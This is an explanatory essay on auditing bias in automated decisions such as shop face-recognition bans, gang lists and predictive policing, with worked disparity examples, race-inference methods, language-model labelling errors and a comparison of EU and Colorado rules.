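By June 2025, more than 35 people had contacted Big Brother Watch to say that shops had wrongly flagged them. In May 2026, the group reported another count, of 21 innocent people over the previous year. If Facewatch sent about 50,000 alerts a month during that year, 21 people would be roughly one for every 28,000 alerts. The real error rate is likely to be higher, because most people have probably never heard of the group, and some of those wrongly ejected would be too embarrassed to complain.

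A run of bad cases doesn't show that errors are common either. The cases come from a group that campaigns against the technology and from journalists looking for stories, so they would not include the thousands of alerts that led staff to a real thief. Facewatch says complaints are extremely rare, but that doesn't show that errors are rare, because shoppers can complain about an entry only after finding out about it.

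The cases also can't show which kind of error is most common. Horan had a bank record, and Long obtained footage that B&M was due to delete three days after staff confronted him. A shopper who had paid in cash and asked a week later might have had no way to prove that an entry was wrong. People who clear their names therefore tend to have good records and the persistence to keep writing emails. Wrong responses may be easier to expose than wrong entries, since the company can see that the shopper isn't on its list.

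A few named cases also cannot show whether guards accuse one ethnic group more readily than another. The shoppers in these stories include a teenager, pensioners and a former police officer, but the reports mostly omit their ethnicity. Even a complete record of it would be little evidence without the ethnicity of everyone else on the list. The FTC's allegations are a reason to check, although they concern a different company, older software and another country.

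Retailers could measure how often entries are wrong by taking a few hundred at random and comparing each accusation with the till records and the full footage of the visit. They would have to do it quickly, because footage is not kept for long. B&M's footage of Long buying cat treats on 9 April would have been gone by early May.

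## What an audit of an automated decision has to examine

An audit of an automated decision has to test every step, because small disparities multiply as people pass from one step to the next. A retailer that checked a random sample of its entries, for example, would learn only how well one step of a shop ban works.

### A process whose model passes

Suppose a city has 10,000 young men in group A and 10,000 in group B, and the two groups behave the same way. Officers record some of the men in incident reports. Analysts put some of the recorded men on a list, a model flags some of the listed men as high-risk, and officers visit some of the flagged men at home.

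| Step | Group A | Group B | Group B's rate divided by group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers record | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 1,500 of 10,000 (15%) | 1.5 |
| Analysts list | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 720 of 1,500 (48%) | 1.2 |
| Model flags | 200 of 400 (50%) | 360 of 720 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Officers visit | 100 of 200 (50%) | 198 of 360 (55%) | 1.1 |
| Whole process | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 198 of 10,000 (1.98%) | 1.98 |

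Men in group B are almost twice as likely to get a visit for the same conduct, because the ratios for recording (1.5), listing (1.2), flagging by the model (1.0) and visits (1.1) multiply to 1.98. An auditor who tested only the model would pass it, because it flagged half of the listed men in each group. Ending the disparity in recording would cut the combined ratio to 1.32, compared with 1.65 for listing and 1.8 for visits.

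Testing each step separately could still miss much of the problem. An auditor who accepted ratios of up to 1.25 would object only to the recording step, and after officers corrected it, the process as a whole would still exceed the auditor's limit.

Even the model's ratio of 1.0 can hide bias against group B. If the groups behave alike and each contains 200 high-risk men, an accurate model would flag 200 of the 720 listed men in group B, or 28 per cent, instead of 360. By flagging an equal share of each group's listed men, the model treats group B's extra records as if they were as reliable as group A's. The sentencing studies that controlled for the recommended sentence made a similar mistake.

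An audit still has to include the model, because a model can increase the bias in its training data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai separated the racial bias already in the COMPAS data from the bias added by models trained on those data, and found that the models increased the bias.

### A test for each step

| Step | Test | Data needed | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in a record or list | Check a random sample against the evidence | Files on people entered and on people considered but left out | Police or shop |
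| Label | Compare it with an independent measure of the outcome | A second outcome for the same people | Courts, hospitals, survey organisations |
| Score | Recalculate it with altered inputs | A working copy of the program, and real cases | Vendor (program), agency (cases) |
| Threshold | Report errors by group at the setting in use | Test results at that setting, and a log of changes | Operator, test laboratory |
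| Human response | Compare overrides by group among people with the same recommendation | Recommendation, decision and reason in each case | Court, police or shop |
| Removal and appeal | Follow entries until somebody removes them | Dates and results of reviews and complaints | Owner of the list |

Inspectors have already used the first test on New York's gang database, but comparing groups takes a larger sample than theirs. If 10 per cent of group A's entries and 15 per cent of group B's lacked proper evidence, an auditor would need about 680 entries from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A sample of entries also leaves out people whom analysts should have listed but didn't. The 1.2 in the invented city could mean that analysts listed men in group B too readily or overlooked men in group A, so the auditor has to read the files of unlisted men as well.

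Recording is the hardest step to test because nobody keeps files on people whom officers saw and chose not to record. The auditor needs evidence about conduct from outside the police, such as victims' descriptions or hospital records. Outside evidence can also test a label. The hospital researchers could show that spending was a poor label for sickness only because they also had the patients' blood tests.

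To test the score, the auditor changes one input and runs the program again, as Lum and colleagues did with San Francisco's booking charges. They could write their own copy of the tool because it was a simple formula. With a complicated commercial program, the vendor has the software and the court or police force has the cases, so the auditor needs both to cooperate.

An auditor needs a log of each change to the threshold, with its date, the reason for it and the person who ordered it. British police chiefs raised the threshold for searches of their national face database to reduce bias and reversed the change the following month, so an audit done in between would have described a setting that forces soon stopped using. The auditor should report misses as well as false positives, but operational records rarely contain the misses. Cameras like those in Essex delete the data of passers-by who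 don't trigger an alert, so only a test with volunteers can show whom the cameras fail to recognise.

To examine the human response, the auditor compares officials' decisions about people who received the same recommendation, counting harsher and more lenient departures from it separately. The comparison should start from the program's recommendation before any pretrial officer adjusts it.

Removals and appeals can create a disparity between groups even when the original errors were evenly divided. Suppose a list wrongly includes 100 people from group A and 100 from group B. Forty of those in group A find out and get their names removed, but only 20 in group B do, perhaps because fewer of them have a lawyer. The list now has 60 wrong entries for group A and 80 for group B.

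### When nobody recorded race

All of these comparisons require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. The New York police record race in their gang database, but Essex Police don't routinely record it for their watchlists, and American law generally bars lenders from collecting it for loans other than mortgages. Regulators and researchers often infer it instead, from surname and address. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses the formula

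Pr(group | surname, place) = Pr(group | surname) × Pr(place | group) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, and a district is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The method multiplies the surname and district figures for each group, which gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black people and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white people. Someone with that surname in that district therefore has an estimated 73 per cent chance of being Black (1.6 ÷ 2.2), and an auditor would probably classify them as Black.

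*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows mathematically that the resulting errors distort the audit. Each inferred group includes people from other groups, so the groups' averages move closer together. Suppose police flag 30 of 100 Black people and 80 of 400 white people, a true gap of 10 percentage points. The method wrongly classifies 20 people from each group. If those errors are unrelated to whom police flag, police flag 28 per cent of the people classified as Black and 20.5 per cent of those classified as white. The measured gap is 7.5 points, although the method classified 92 per cent of people correctly.

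Errors can also exaggerate a gap. White people whom the method takes for Black mostly live in Black neighbourhoods, where police may flag more people of every race. If police flagged 8 of those 20 white people, but only 4 of the 20 Black people classified as white, the measured rates would be 34 and 19 per cent, widening the gap to 15 points. Xin and colleagues linked car insurance premiums in North Carolina to voter records, which record people's self-reported race, and found that errors could distort the gap in either direction. Earlier studies of mortgages had mostly found that inferred race exaggerated disparities.

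American regulators have relied on inferred race anyway, in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics objected that such guesses could not support actions with large financial consequences. Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers also provide for inferred race. An auditor who has nothing better should report a range of possible disparities, because a small measured gap may only reflect misclassification. It would be better to ask a random sample of people for their ethnicity and link the answers to what happened to them, which would show which way the errors run.

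A 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act has made it easier to use real data on ethnicity to detect and correct bias. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, organisations that build or use AI systems may exceptionally process this data, but only if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias, and may not give other parties access. Read literally, the ban on access could shut out an independent auditor, and the deletion rule makes it hard to check later whether the bias has come back. The amendment also does not require organisations that only use a system, rather than build it, to look for bias.

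### Lists that nobody can check, and files that nobody will show

An auditor can test how consistently officials apply a list's criteria even without an independent record of who belongs to a gang or poses a terrorist threat. Two trained readers could judge the same files separately, without seeing the original decisions. If they disagreed about a third of the files, the criteria would be leaving much of the choice to the individual reader.

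An auditor can also adapt the résumé studies of hiring by writing fictional case files that differ only in the person's name and neighbourhood, then comparing how often officers nominate each version. Officers who knew about the test might be unusually careful, so finding a gap would be stronger evidence of bias than finding no gap would be of fairness. The test also can't detect bias in officers' choice of which incidents to write up.

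Testing the entries requires access to the files. Official inspectors in New York and California obtained them, but outside researchers often depend on luck. Lum and colleagues had forms that public defenders had saved, and the estimate of Muslims' share of the terrorism watchlist came from a leak. An auditor hired by a software company has full access to the model but perhaps none to the police files behind it.

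An agency that refuses to open its files could still publish totals, which identify nobody. For the invented city, ten numbers are enough to calculate every ratio in the first table: each group's size and how many of its members officers recorded, analysts listed, the model flagged and officers visited. The totals would show where a disparity arises but not whether the groups' conduct differed, so an inspector would mainly use them to decide which files to request.

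### Language models that read notes and write labels

Language models can enter a decision process in two places. They can turn free text, such as police notes, into a score or a data field. They can also label large numbers of records, which developers then use to train or test another model. The recent experiments on this come from university admissions and job advertisements, so they show how errors arise but not how large those errors would be in police or court files.

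Free text already contains judgments. If an officer writes that a teenager is "known to associate with gang members" and a language model converts the note into a field reading "gang link: yes", the model has recorded the officer's opinion as a fact. People who later use the field may never see the original note.

Text also reveals group membership. In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, a simple model compared the encoded text of one man's application with that of one woman's and correctly identified which was which 99.6 per cent of the time. They warn that deleting the obvious signs often fails to hide group membership, because other signs remain in the text.

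In one study, language models made male and female versions of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles, family terms and occupations such as "waitress". An auditor could do the same with case notes and compare the scores, but this would test only how the model scores the notes, not how officers wrote them. If officers call one group's behaviour "aggressive" and describe the same behaviour in another group as "upset", changing the names would not change those words.

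When a test of this kind finds a bias, the cause may not be obvious. An Amazon hiring program once marked down résumés containing words like "women's", and most people blamed past hiring bias. Isley and colleagues suggest that the program may instead have used signs of sex to make up for missing information, as they suspect their own model did. The remedy would be a better label if past hiring was the cause, and better inputs if missing information was.

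In the study that tested them, language models also produced the better inputs when they scored each application against items written by experts. For case notes, that would mean asking a model whether the note describes a weapon and who saw it, rather than how dangerous the person seems. An auditor could compare each answer with the note, though the answers would still depend on the officer's account.

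Machine-made labels have a different weakness, because they can miss many cases without the usual check revealing it. That check is to read a sample of the flagged records and count the mistakes. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a small language model to mark 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and then estimated the difference in pay between remote and other jobs. The model missed 55 per cent of the remote postings. The usual check would have found very few mistakes, because in every category of job the model wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the postings that weren't remote.

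The model caught postings that mentioned remote work at the top of a short text and missed those that mentioned it once in a long text, and longer postings tended to be for better-paid jobs. As a result, remote work appeared to raise pay by about 9 per cent, when the corrected figure was about 15. Two-thirds of that error came from which postings the model missed rather than how many. Labelling more postings would not have helped. In 200 repeated samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval never contained the corrected figure.

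Suppose a model searches police notes for threats. It reads 1,000 notes about each of two groups, and 100 in each set describe a threat. Officers write short notes about group A and long ones about group B, and the model finds 80 of the threats in the first set and 45 in the second. Nearly every note it flags does describe a threat, so the labels pass the usual check for false alarms, but group A appears to make threats about 1.8 times as often as group B. A program trained on these labels would learn a difference that doesn't exist.

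To catch such errors, Farahat had readers check unflagged records as well as flagged ones. This takes many readings because misses are scattered through the unflagged records, and in the largest group one reading could stand for 300 of them. The readers also worked without seeing the salaries. When a person read postings with the salary in view, judgments of whether a job was remote varied with pay about three times as steeply, though Farahat calls this evidence suggestive. Readers who check case notes should therefore not know the person's race or what happened to them later. Farahat allows a language model to be one of the two readers, which is cheaper but risky if it tends to miss the same passages as the model that wrote the labels.

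The model in the job study was small, with 7 billion parameters, and today's best models would probably miss far fewer postings. But auditors would still need to check which records a model misses.

### Is upstream bias the vendor's responsibility?

A software company can object that it didn't arrest anyone or put anyone on a list. It can't send the police to different parks, and if it were held responsible for every biased record in its customers' files, it might stop selling even the tools that improve on human judgment. The objection is correct about the 1.5 in the invented city, because no change to the software would lower it.

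A company that chooses to predict arrests knows, or could easily learn, that arrests are an uneven measure of crime, and it could have chosen a different label. It also knows how much each input changes the score, so it can warn a buyer that a single officer's entry is enough to change a recommendation.

The buyer controls most of the rest, including the list, the threshold and the response. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, states that harmful bias "could also result from the actions of the deployers", meaning the organisations that use a system. A vendor that has tested only its model can say that the model adds no disparity, but not that the decisions are fair. The vendor and the buyer could each test their own steps and call the results acceptable, so someone also has to be responsible for the combined ratio. The agency that makes the final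 decision is best placed to do this, since it already has most of the records and can require the vendor's cooperation in the contract.

### What current rules require

The AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out providers' data duties for "high-risk" systems. Providers must examine where their data came from, how people labelled them, and their own assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also look for possible bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For a predictive policing program, a provider that took these duties seriously would have to ask whether arrests measure crime, and whether patrols affect the records the program learns from next.

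However, Article 10 covers only the data used to train, validate and test a model. If developers build a system without training, the article covers only the testing data. The Commission's summary sounds broader, but it has no legal force. Face-matching software is trained, so the article covers the pictures used to train it, but it doesn't mention the watchlists that police load into it. A gang database that officers search by name may not count as an AI system.

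The article also requires representative data. Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels could do much more harm than missing members of a group, so an auditor could easily spend too much time checking representativeness. Their paper adds that providers must guess what counts as a sufficient search for bias under the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Deployers who control the input data must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. A watchlist might count as input data, but a representative list can still contain the wrong people. Six months of logs is also too little to follow an entry that police review only every two or three years.

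Article 26 is stricter about searching recorded footage for a suspect's face. Police need authorisation from a court or an independent authority no later than 48 hours after the search, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect from verifiable facts. They must document each use and may not base a decision that harms somebody on the match alone. They must also send regulators annual reports, but can leave out sensitive operational data, which an auditor might need.

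These duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Legislators postponed the dates partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one.

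Some deployers will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale. The method doesn't average the results, so mild effects on some rights can't hide a serious harm to another. But it also doesn't use numerical scores, and an assessor could complete it without calculating how much more often police visit one group than another.

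Colorado's approach relies more on the people affected. The state repealed and replaced its 2024 AI law on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), describes its contents. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, its known limits and the kinds of data they trained it on. Deployers must notify people before using a system in an important decision. If the decision goes against somebody, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language and say what part the system played. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a meaningful human review.

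| Step | EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 26 | Colorado SB 26-189, as 葉 describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in a record or list | Relevant and representative input data, if the deployer controls them | Correction of wrong data on request |
| Label | Examination of labelling, assumptions and bias | Disclosure of the kinds of training data |
| Score | Representative testing data | Disclosure of known limits |
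| Threshold | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Human response | Competent oversight, but no comparison between groups | Human review on request |
| Removal and appeal | Logs for at least six months | Explanation within 30 days, then review |

Colorado's right to correct data could have helped someone like Danielle Horan, whom a shop put on a list for a theft she didn't commit. But it corrects one person's data at a time, and only helps people who learn of the decision and can prove the data is wrong. None of the duties that 葉 lists requires a deployer to compare its decisions across groups.

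The law also leaves out most of the systems in the bail, policing and shop-ban disputes. The important decisions it covers include those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits, and its definition of the technology excludes databases and some natural-language tools. California's new rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, but they apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so they don't cover police forces or courts. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires yearly independent audits, but 葉 contrasts that law with Colorado's focus on decisions about individuals.

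In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. If a system contributes to illegal discrimination, state courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. These liability rules partly address the vendors' objection.

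Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the attorney general plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and it has a point that companies can't plan around a promise of leniency. But a policy aimed at intentional violations would miss most of the upstream bias in the invented city, where an officer might record a few too many men in group B and an analyst might list a few too many of the men recorded, without either intending the result.
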